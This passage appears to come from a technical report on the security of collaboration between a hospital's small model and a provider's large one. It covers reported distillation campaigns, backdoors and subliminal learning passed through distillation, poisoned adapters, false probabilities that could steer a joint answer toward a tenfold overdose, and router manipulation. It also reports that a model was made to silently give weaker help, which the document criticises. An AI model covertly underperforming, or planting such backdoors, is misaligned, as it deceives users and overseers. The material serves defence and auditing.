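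The September report describes campaigns by seven companies, including those three. Anthropic calls Alibaba's the largest it has ever measured.

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September report | Period in the September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
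| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

These counts include more than training examples. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning data it had already collected, and some of the Moonshot and DeepSeek traffic was customers' requests that the companies had secretly forwarded to Claude.

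Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. A hospital that uses the large model through a reseller could therefore unknowingly supply transcripts, including its patients' details, to someone copying the model.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

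China rejected the accusations the next day. The Commerce Ministry called them baseless, described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, 2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (AP, *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP. DeepSeek had denied a narrower charge a year earlier, when it told reviewers of a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

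The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, but its reply doesn't address Anthropic's allegation of fake accounts and stolen payment cards, which is a separate issue from whether distillation is legitimate.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic's counts, if accurate, show that the companies collected a great deal of data, but not how much it improved their models. NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development, but this inference is weak. Direct evidence would require training the same model with and without the collected data, which only the accused companies could do.

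The advisory's dates also raise doubts. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. Later updates to R1 and V3 could explain some of the entries, but GPT-5 is still outside the stated period. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for detail, though it doesn't refute the main accusation.

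A rough calculation suggests that distillation can't replace the bulk of a large model's training. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February account come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002 per cent of that total. Even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2 per cent. Copied answers could still matter a lot in the final stages of training, where developers use much smaller sets of worked examples to teach reasoning and tool use, the abilities that Anthropic says the companies targeted.

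Distillation therefore probably saved these companies time and money in developing some valuable skills, but the public evidence does not show that it is the core of their work. Anthropic also has an interest in that stronger claim, because it supports US export controls on chips and argues that the campaigns reinforce the case for them.

### Withholding logits and reasoning

The simplest defence is to send less information. Withholding logits stops the rank attack and does not affect ordinary chat customers, but it rules out edge-side fusion, FedMKT and any other scheme that needs the large model's probabilities.

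Reasoning traces are harder to withhold, because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. Anthropic encrypts each trace and returns it to the customer, who sends it back with the next message. Copiers found they could make Claude reveal the trace by changing the conversation around it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a countermeasure. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, and for all accounts on the newest models, the service checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a trace are unchanged, and returns an error if they aren't. Customers can choose to drop the trace instead of receiving an error, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes.

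This could interfere with the hospital's own defences. Suppose its gatekeeper detects, at the fourth message, that the first one included a patient's name. If it removes the name from the history, the next request fails or the model loses its earlier reasoning, so the hospital would have to start a new conversation. The gatekeeper should therefore check every message before it first leaves the hospital.

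Hiding the reasoning also rules out LaDa in its usual form. The provider could have the model write a separate explanation for the hospital, but that explanation would also be good training data for a student model.

### Monitoring use

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions whose traffic looks like that of a whole enterprise. Anthropic says the signs of distillation are a high volume of requests in a few areas, very repetitive prompts, and subjects that are valuable for training.

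A hospital's traffic could easily look like a copying campaign. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. The hospital in the earlier example sends 1,000 notes a day, all about medicine and probably with the same instruction each time. In five months it would exceed the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Volume and repetition therefore can't distinguish a large legitimate customer from a copier. Verified identities are more useful, as is evidence that accounts belong together, such as shared payment details or synchronised traffic.

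Monitoring also conflicts with the hospital's privacy, because the provider has to inspect requests and keep some record of them. If the hospital insists on immediate deletion, the provider loses some of the evidence it could use to detect copying. The two sides could agree that the provider keeps counts, times and account details but not the text of requests, though this would make it harder to recognise prompts designed to extract reasoning.

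People who copy models also adapt to defences. Anthropic reports that one company tried more than 12,000 different requests to find which would reveal Claude's reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts may do little against someone who can find the requests that get through and repeat them. Zhipu gave up on one well-protected Claude model and switched to an older one and to another company's model. A provider therefore has to protect every model that is still good enough to copy.

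### Altered answers

NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the collected data are less useful. If the copier doesn't notice, it may train its model on thousands of slightly wrong answers. But the agencies also report that the accused companies test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, which a hospital that trusts its provider is less likely to do.

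The harm to a legitimate partner depends on how often the provider wrongly suspects it. Anthropic says its current detection system has a false-positive rate of less than 0.1 per cent, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If the rate were 0.1 per cent per request and the provider degraded the flagged answers, a hospital making 1,000 requests a day would receive about one degraded answer a day. If the provider flagged whole accounts instead, every answer a wrongly flagged hospital received would be degraded.

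In collaborative decoding, even a mild alteration can change the combined answer. Suppose the large model gives glucose 50 per cent and naloxone 10, while the small model gives them 30 and 48. With α = 0.3, the combined values are 36.0 per cent for glucose and 36.6 for naloxone, so the program picks naloxone. If the provider moves five percentage points from naloxone to glucose, the combined values become 37.5 and 35.1, and the program picks glucose. Glucose is the large model's top answer either way, so a provider that tested only the large model's answers would conclude that the alteration was harmless.

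Anthropic has already had to abandon a similar measure. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a technical document that the model would give less effective help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible (Willison, 2026). The restriction targeted AI development in general, not distillation specifically, but the argument for hiding it applies to both. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms.

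That argument may hold for a chat service with anonymous customers, but a hospital needs to know when it hasn't received the agreed model's real answer. Silently altering answers is by definition a failure of output integrity, and the hospital couldn't tell it apart from sabotage. The contract should require the provider to refuse openly if it suspects copying.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark helps the provider prove copying afterwards. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes a scheme in which a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. If the key marks half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in ordinary text are favoured.

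A student trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the same preference. Suppose 51 per cent of its tokens are favoured, when chance would give 50 per cent. In 1,000 tokens, that is 10 more than expected, which is within the standard deviation of about 16. In 100,000 tokens, it is 1,000 more, or over six standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) reports detecting such traces even when only 5 per cent of a student's training text was watermarked. Rewriting the text before training would weaken the trace.

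Watermarks are poorly suited to collaborative decoding because the hospital's program chooses the tokens and the small model has most of the influence on that choice. The provider would have to build the watermark's preference for certain tokens into the probabilities it sends. This is another small alteration and belongs on the agreed list of approximations.

The space that a model's logits occupy is set by its output matrix and is practically unique to the model, so it can serve as a fingerprint to identify it. If a competitor's service produces logits in the same space as the provider's model, it is almost certainly using the provider's output matrix. The provider could use this to detect a hospital that resold the emulator without retraining its last layer, but not to detect a distilled student, which has its own output matrix.

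### The October claim

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that, on early evidence, new methods reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the methods include limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and bans and usage caps for persistent offenders. ANI also reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

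The figure covers only reasoning tokens, which Reuters quotes the company as putting at "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Copiers can still train on final answers and on transcripts they buy from others. The estimate is also the company's own and can include only the extraction that the company detects, so a copier who got past the classifier would make the reduction look larger than it was.

Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90 per cent would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three companies in the February account collected in total. Cutting them by 99 per cent would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic reported in September that distillation can deliver significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it hasn't published how many fewer, so nobody outside the company can tell whether either reduction would make copying unprofitable.

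## Testing for harmful behaviour passed on in training

Training on another organisation's outputs can copy harmful behaviour along with useful skills. The hospital takes this risk when its small model learns from the provider's answers or logits, and the provider takes the same risk when it accepts adapters, logits or synthetic notes from the hospital. An accuracy test is a poor check for either party, because an attacker can leave most of a model's answers intact and change only the few that matter to the attack.

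### Backdoors that survive distillation

A teacher's backdoor usually reaches the student only if the training texts contain some trace of the trigger. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six published backdoors that make Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. They distilled each teacher's logits into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. With the trigger in the prompt, the teachers gave harmful answers 10 to 93 per cent of the time, and the students less than 6 per cent. Most of the triggers hardly ever occur in Alpaca, so the students had almost nothing to learn them from.

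De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from several words that are each common in the training texts but rarely all occur together. A single trigger word shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, usually without changing its answer, and the student learns from many such shifts. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama taught a 3-billion-parameter one, the size of the hospital's model, up to about 60 per cent of the student's answers to triggered prompts were harmful. The distillation texts were clean, and the teacher still did well on standard benchmarks.

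They repeated the test with other models, and with a second backdoor that makes the model answer in French:

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, with / without trigger | French answers, with / without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3 / 45.3% | 49.7 / 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3 / 5.1% | 62.8 / 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7 / 21.1% | 68.6 / 3.3% |

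The 63.3 per cent figure makes the harmful-answer results look more alarming than they are. The Qwen student gave harmful answers almost half the time without the trigger, so a routine safety test would catch it. The trigger made no difference to the Mistral student. The French backdoor is stronger evidence, because it stayed hidden without the trigger and passed between models from different companies.

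The attacker also has to guess which texts the student will train on. In one test, De Muri and colleagues chose the trigger words from Alpaca. A student distilled on Alpaca gave harmful answers 23.9 per cent of the time, but students distilled on two other datasets did so 7.8 and 8.9 per cent of the time, which is no higher than the 10 per cent or so that students of a clean teacher reached without a trigger. Triggers chosen more carefully, however, often carried over to students distilled on unexpected datasets.

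The hospital can make guessing harder by keeping its distillation texts secret, except in FedMKT, where both sides train on the same public texts. A fixed public dataset stops a provider from planting suspected records in it, but also lets a malicious provider see exactly which words to use.

### Backdoors that a test of the teacher misses

Some backdoors are inactive in the teacher and work only in the student. *BackWeak* (2025) discusses one such attack on image classifiers, SCAR, and criticises it for requiring heavy computation and a specially optimised trigger. An optimised pattern may fool a clean classifier too, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the student learned a backdoor. Even so, a hospital should not assume that a student has no backdoor because tests found none in its teacher.

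A student model can also acquire a backdoor from a clean teacher. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the attacker tampers only with the images used for distillation. The attacker adds manipulated images that the teacher already assigns to the class the attacker wants. With 10 per cent of the images poisoned, the student acquired a backdoor and remained competitive on normal images. Both attacks involve image models, and language models may behave differently. The hospital should still find out where its distillation questions come from, even if it trusts whoever answers them.

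### Biased answers that become more common

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) considers an attack by a contractor who writes a few of the examples used to train the teacher. This attacker has much less power than a malicious provider. In one case, the student trained from that teacher correctly summarises a complaint about broken glass, then recommends an invented shop. The medical equivalent would be a sound discharge summary that ends by recommending one company's drug.

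With 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25 per cent of the teacher's instruction data, the teacher gave biased answers on the targeted task 69.4 per cent of the time and the student 76.9 per cent. This attack is designed to leave other tasks unaffected. A second version is designed to spread the bias to as many tasks as possible, and under it the student gave biased answers roughly 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher on tasks that were not part of the distillation.

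The 29-fold increase makes a sample of the teacher's answers a poor guide to the student's behaviour. If the hospital found a suspicious recommendation in 1 per cent of the provider's answers and accepted that rate, its own model might make such recommendations in 29 per cent of answers on some new task. The increase doesn't mean that most answers were biased, because the starting rate may have been very low. Filters for odd wording, bias detectors and language-model judges all failed to stop the attack, probably in part because a recommendation at the end of a good summary reads like normal text.

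### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which a prompt tells the teacher that it is obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and the teacher then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A copy of the same model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

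A backdoor can pass from teacher to student by the same route. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on the teacher's probabilities for about 90,000 number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5 per cent for the teachers, and neither did so on other prompts. Training on only the numbers the teacher chose, without its probabilities, required 4.5 million sequences, and the students' rate peaked at 17 per cent.

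In another experiment, training on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess raised a 27-billion-parameter student's rate of attempted cheating from 10.9 to 58.3 per cent of games. All the training data in these experiments came from the altered teacher, so the results don't show what would happen if only a small share of the data were poisoned.

### Why a shared base model matters

Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same base model. Suppose the base model's weights are θ₀ and the teacher's are θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. The student starts at θ₀. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to a small change in each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference by one step of gradient descent with step size η, its weights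 change by ηJᵀJΔ. The part of this change that points along Δ is proportional to

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's altered weights or leaves its distance along Δ unchanged, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from a different base model, its weights don't correspond to the teacher's, and the argument no longer applies.

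This limits the risk for a hospital whose small model is unrelated to the provider's large one. There is no such assurance if the provider also supplied the small model, or if the hospital trains on an emulator, which contains layers from the large model.

The argument also doesn't rule out transfer between unrelated models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between small, unrelated models trained on number sequences. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from an unaltered model.

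| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students somewhat worse at predicting text.

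Results for larger models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student trained on the same sequences did so in 57 to 80 per cent. Each setting had only one run, but a smaller test with two runs per student showed the same gap.

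Giving the student a different base model from the teacher offers much less protection when the training data are ordinary sentences. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model write short answers to general questions while favouring a chosen person, country or religion. They filtered out every reference to the target, then trained students from other model families on 20,000 of these answers. When the target was Ronald Reagan, an 8-billion-parameter Llama named him as its favourite 74 per cent of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen did so 96 per cent of the time. For Catholicism, the rates were 40 per cent for Llama and 12 per cent for Qwen. Students trained on clean answers never named either target.

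The preference survived 11 defences that clean the data before training. One had another model paraphrase every answer, and another used a judge given an exact description of the attack. The hospital would receive sentences from the provider rather than lists of numbers, so this result is more relevant to it than the weak transfer between Pythia and OLMo. A different base model is still worth using, but the hospital also needs to test the student.

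### Poisoned adapters

In the other direction, the hospital can corrupt the provider's model by returning a poisoned adapter. Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *The Philosopher's Stone*, attached such adapters to a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA that could run commands on a computer. When a user asked it to install a code editor, the model downloaded and ran a harmless script, standing in for malware, from the attacker's address. When half of the data used to plant the behaviour was poisoned, the attack succeeded for 86 of 100 rewordings of the request and never affected unrelated commands. A simpler method succeeded for at most 64. In a similar test with phishing emails, the stronger method didn't work at all.

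Dong and colleagues needed much less poisoned data in a medical test. They tuned ChatGLM2, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 10,000 medical questions and answers, of which 100 were poisoned. When a prompt included the Chinese for "Please recommend an effective drug", the model named the attacker's invented product more than 92.5 per cent of the time. Patients and staff might type that phrase without any help from the attacker. GPT-4 and human raters found the poisoned adapters' ordinary answers about as good as those of clean ones, or better. Dong and colleagues tried analysing the weights, scanning for likely triggers and retraining on clean data, but none of these fully detected or removed the attack.

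How far these figures apply depends on the scheme. The attackers trained each adapter on a model they could run, while a hospital in offsite-tuning has only the emulator. A backdoor trained on the emulator may weaken when the provider moves the adapter to the full model. In FedCoLLM, the provider averages several adapters and distils the result into the large model. A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably fade during distillation, as it did in De Muri and colleagues' first experiment. But it could remain in the shared adapter, which every other hospital receives in the next round.

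### False logits and poisoned synthetic notes

FedMKT's server uses a client's logits only if they have the lowest loss, so false logits must still give the correct answer a high probability. Recomputing the loss prevents a hospital from misreporting it, but not from manipulating the probabilities of wrong answers. Suppose the large model gives the correct dose a probability of 60 per cent and an honest hospital gives it 70 per cent, for losses of 0.51 and 0.36. A malicious hospital knows the public answer, so it gives the correct dose 90 per cent and a tenfold overdose the other 10 per cent. Its loss is 0.11, so the server selects its logits, and the large model learns to rank the overdose second, after the correct dose.

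Some evidence suggests that such low-ranked tokens matter. Tang and colleagues also trained students on a teacher's probabilities for text that contained no animal names. When they removed the animal names from the training loss as well, most of the transfer disappeared, so much of the preference must have come from the teacher's probabilities for these absent words. A small model can also influence larger ones. In these experiments, a 160-million-parameter model passed its preference to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters.

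The server can compare the hospitals' probabilities for each token and investigate any wrong answer to which only one hospital gives a high probability. LaDa offers less to check, because its public questions come without answers and the models exchange written reasoning.

A hospital could also poison the synthetic notes it sends, perhaps to make the large model favour one treatment. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A provider can therefore weaken this attack by mixing each hospital's notes with plenty of text from elsewhere. Mixing may not help against ordinary backdoors, because earlier research found that a small, fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant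 one.

The poisoner may be a third party. *Dark Distillation* (2025) shows that someone can plant a backdoor in a condensed set of artificial images without access to the original photographs. If the same is true of synthetic notes, anyone who handles the file between the hospital and the provider could poison it. A digital signature would reveal a change made in transit, but not poison that the sender added before signing.

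### Discarding the outlier

When several hospitals contribute to one adapter, the provider can limit the effect of a malicious one by using *robust aggregation*, which means combining the updates in a way that gives extreme values little influence. Suppose ten hospitals each report a value for the same weight. Nine report 0.1 and one reports 1.0. The mean is

(9 × 0.1 + 1.0) / 10 = 0.19

while the median, the middle value, is 0.1. If the malicious hospital reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 10.09 and the median doesn't change.

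Honest hospitals never agree this closely, so an attacker can still shift the median. If nine honest values run from 0.06 to 0.14 in steps of 0.01, their median is 0.10. One attacker reporting a very high value moves it to 0.105, and four move it to 0.12. The result stays within the honest range, but attackers can push it in the same direction every round. The median also limits the influence of honest hospitals that differ from the rest. A children's hospital might report unusual values because its patients need different doses, and the shared model would then learn little from it. With only two hospitals, the median is the same as the mean and offers no protection.

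### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, so the provider cannot compute a median. In the first example, the provider would see a total of 1.9, the same total it would see if ten hospitals had each reported 0.19. Hiding the individual updates keeps the provider from studying a hospital's patients, but also prevents it from noticing an attack by a single hospital.

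One compromise is to add up the updates in small groups. If the ten hospitals form five pairs, four pairs have a mean of 0.1 and the fifth has a mean of 0.55. The median of the five means is 0.1, so the attack fails. But each hospital's update is combined with only one other, so a partner that colludes with the provider can expose it.

Another approach requires each hospital to prove cryptographically that its update is within a size limit, without revealing the update. With a limit of 0.2, the attacker can raise the total only to 1.1 and the mean to 0.11. The limit reduces the damage in each round, but an attacker could still build up a backdoor from many small updates.

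In *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) keep the updates encrypted throughout training, even while the server computes on them. From time to time, the parties decrypt and inspect a separate copy of the combined update, with random noise added for privacy. Training continues from the encrypted version without the noise. On a standard set of handwritten characters, the final test loss was 1.09, compared with 2.37 when every client added noise to its own update. The estimated privacy loss (ε) was also lower, 4.32 compared with 7.26, though this estimate comes from simulated attacks and isn't a proven bound.

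Inspecting the combined update can show that training has gone wrong, but it doesn't identify the hospital responsible, and it may not reveal a backdoor that leaves normal accuracy intact. Of these three approaches, grouping seems the most useful against a single malicious hospital, provided enough independent hospitals take part to form groups larger than pairs.

### An acceptance test

Either party can run the following test on a dataset, an adapter or a finished student before using it:

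1. Record which model produced the material, which base model that came from and who has handled the file. Check its signature, and keep an untouched copy of the receiving model.
2. Build a trial model on an isolated machine with no network access or real tools. For a dataset, train a copy of the receiving model on it. For an adapter, attach it to the intended model. A finished student is already a trial model.
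3. Build a control from the same base model with the same training settings, using material from an independent source.
4. Compare the two models' accuracy on the intended task and on tasks that the material didn't cover, because a bias may be most frequent there.
5. Give both models pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a drug, a ward, a date or the patient's sex. Include the stock phrases that staff use every day. Look for details that change the trial model's answers but not the control's.
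6. Ask open questions about which drugs, suppliers and treatments each model prefers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so count preferences for a whole class of drugs as well as for single products.
7. If there is a LoRA adapter, inspect its weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits by comparing the adapter with directions that stand for words in the base model. The method doesn't need the training data.
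8. If the trial model will also train on patient records, repeat the canary audit. According to Duddu and colleagues, an attacker can design poison that makes a model behave more differently across demographic groups, which makes it easier to infer a patient's sensitive attributes.

The test's main limitation is that it can't detect a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the prompts, even if there are ten thousand of them. If the French backdoor's 23.5 per cent rate is typical, ten prompts with the right trigger would reveal a backdoor 93 per cent of the time.

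The triggers in De Muri and colleagues' main experiments each combined three tokens. A thousand common words can form about 166 million different sets of three, and testing them all at one per second would take more than five years. Long prompts make the search faster. A nonsense prompt containing 300 of the thousand words covers 2.7 per cent of the sets, so 100 such prompts, each with a new random selection, would cover about 93 per cent. With 10,000 possible words, the same coverage would take about 1,000 times as many prompts. The other words in a long prompt might also prevent the backdoor from activating.

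Subtle changes are also hard to detect. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the trained model sometimes revealed their attack, but worked less well when the model showed the preference only after a password. Comparing the model with a control fails if both learned from the same contaminated source.

A pass applies only to the exact model tested. If the hospital distils an accepted model into a smaller one, it has to test the smaller model separately, because a backdoor that was dormant in the original could become active. Testing a trained model also can't detect false probabilities that a provider sends later, when the two models are writing an answer.

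## Checking the answers two models produce together

A provider can change a joint answer by sending false probabilities while the models generate it, without altering either model's weights. The fusion formula determines how far these probabilities can shift the answer.

### How far false probabilities can steer an answer

Take edge-side fusion in which the hospital's program always picks the most probable token. Suppose a malicious provider wants token t, and the small model prefers another token, i. The provider's most effective lie is to report a probability of 1 for t and 0 for everything else. The combined values are then

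p(t) = α + (1 − α) p_S(t)

p(i) = (1 − α) p_S(i)

and t wins whenever

p_S(i) − p_S(t) < α / (1 − α)

The left side is the small model's lead for its own choice. The right side depends only on the large model's weight:

| α | Largest lead the provider can overturn |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 points |
| 0.2 | 25 points |
| 0.3 | 43 points |
| 0.4 | 67 points |
| 0.5 | 100 points |

At α = 0.3, the value in the DecodeLeak tests, a confident small model can prevent a dishonest provider from changing a drug name. In the earlier example, the small model gave naloxone 80 per cent and flumazenil 10 per cent, a lead of 70 points. If the provider assigns all its probability to flumazenil, the combined values are 0.37 for flumazenil and 0.56 for naloxone, so naloxone still ranks first.

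The small model may assign a high probability to the name of the drug but a lower one to the dose. Suppose it gives "5" milligrams of morphine 60 per cent and "50" 20 per cent, a lead of 40 points. By reporting false probabilities, the provider can bring the combined probability of "50" to 44 per cent and that of "5" to 42 per cent, so the answer recommends ten times the right dose. If the small model's most likely token is below 43 per cent, the provider can force any token in the vocabulary, even one to which the small model assigns zero probability.

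A provider can overturn the small model's choice with false probabilities that look ordinary. It needs a gap between the probabilities it reports for its target and for the small model's choice of (1 − α)/α times the small model's lead, or 2.33 times at α = 0.3. A lead of 20 points therefore takes a gap of 47, which the provider could exceed by reporting 70 per cent for its target and 20 per cent for the small model's choice. Large models often produce distributions like that without any tampering, so a filter for high certainty would mostly catch honest answers.

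Sampling tokens from p doesn't help much either. The forced token then appears with probability α + (1 − α)p_S(t), which is at least 30 per cent when α = 0.3, however low a probability the small model gives it.

The bound also depends on averaging probabilities. Some programs average their logarithms instead, which gives each token a score of p_L^α · p_S^(1−α). Under that rule, a provider can lower naloxone's score to about 0.002 by reporting its probability as one in a billion instead of the honest 10 per cent and adding the difference to glucose. Glucose then wins with a score of 0.105, although the small model gave it only 5 per cent. Because either party can almost rule out a token by reporting a near-zero probability, a hospital that averages logarithms should set a minimum for the values it accepts.

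In cloud-side fusion, the provider picks the token and can ignore the small model entirely, so its influence on the answer has no bound. Edge-side fusion exposes more of the large model, but it is the only mode in which the hospital can limit that influence.

The hospital can also log every step at which the joint choice differed from the small model's own. Any token that the provider forced will be in that log, and a pharmacist could check just the drug names and doses in it. The log won't show the full effect of an attack, because both models read the forced token and may agree on everything that follows from it. The hospital could also reject tokens to which the small model gives a probability below, say, 5 per cent. That would stop arbitrary insertions, but "50" would still pass. It would also prevent the large model from supplying a drug that the small model doesn't know, which may be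 what the hospital is paying for.

The hospital has a weight of 0.7, so it can force any token. That hardly matters if only the hospital uses the answer, but a provider should not endorse a joint answer that an insurer or a court might rely on.

### More than two models

If N models have equal weight and m of them are malicious and agree on a target, then by the same algebra they can overturn an average lead of up to m/(N − m) among the honest models. One malicious model in three can overturn a lead of up to 50 percentage points, one in five up to 25, and one in ten up to about 11. Adding models therefore helps, as long as they are independent.

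Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) present *MoCo*, a software library with 26 ways of combining models, including this kind of averaging. Collaboration beat the single models in 61.0 per cent of their settings. They tested only cooperative models and leave open how malicious ones would affect performance and integrity.

One of the library's methods looks especially easy to abuse. It ranks the models on a set of test questions, then adds the probabilities from the best few and subtracts those from the worst few. A malicious member could do well on the test questions and give false probabilities later. It could also fail the test questions on purpose, so that the program subtracts its probabilities, and then suppress the right drug by giving that drug a probability of 1.

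The usual remedy is to discard outliers. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026), a study of predictions made jointly by separately owned models, lists one earlier project that does this with poisoned predictions. Like taking the median of two hospitals' updates, discarding outliers gives no protection when a hospital and one provider are the only contributors. Seo and colleagues also require that nobody sees an individual model's prediction, only the combined result. This protects each owner but also hides false contributions, just as secure aggregation hides poisoned updates.

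### Manipulating the router

An attacker who can influence a router's decision can lower the quality of an answer, raise its cost or expose a note, without tampering with either model. The attacker only needs to write something the router reads, such as a patient's message or a referral letter.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, searched for short strings of tokens that, when added to a question, make a router choose the stronger, more expensive model. One such string works on almost any question, so an attacker can prepare it in advance. The attack succeeded with or without knowledge of the router's internals, including against commercial routers, and the added string did not make the answers worse. Because the strings tend to look like gibberish, the obvious defence is to block text with high perplexity, but the researchers evaded it by searching for strings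 with low perplexity.

For a commercial service, this mainly raises the bill. GPT-4o cost 30 cents per whole-record question in the Minions tests. At that price, a hospital that handles 1,000 notes a day and sends a fifth of them to the large model would pay about 60 dollars a day, or about 300 if every note carried such a string. The loss of privacy is more serious, because the router sends each of those notes to the provider in full.

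An attacker could also push a hard question towards the weak model, possibly without using special strings. Yuan and colleagues explain that a router for devices weighs the difficulty of a request against network conditions and server load, and may keep a request local when the link is congested. Someone who can slow the hospital's connection can therefore lower the quality of its answers without reading or changing any packets. Yuan and colleagues also note that moving a long conversation to another model takes more resources with every turn, so a router that decides turn by turn tends to keep using the same model. An attacker who gets the first turn sent to the weak model may therefore keep the rest of the conversation there.

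Other routers let the small model try the question first and escalate if its reasoning looks uncertain, for instance if several attempts disagree. Yuan and colleagues report that this method is considerably more accurate than classifying the prompt. It probably also resists meaningless strings better, but a referral letter that contradicts itself about a diagnosis would create real uncertainty and trigger escalation.

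The dependable protection is a pair of fixed rules outside the router. Notes above a certain sensitivity never leave the hospital, and questions about doses never go to the small model alone. A question that falls under both rules goes to a clinician. The hospital can also track the share of requests that go to the large model, broken down by the source of the text. A jump in that share for one clinic's letters would be worth investigating.

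### Instructions that pass from one model to the other

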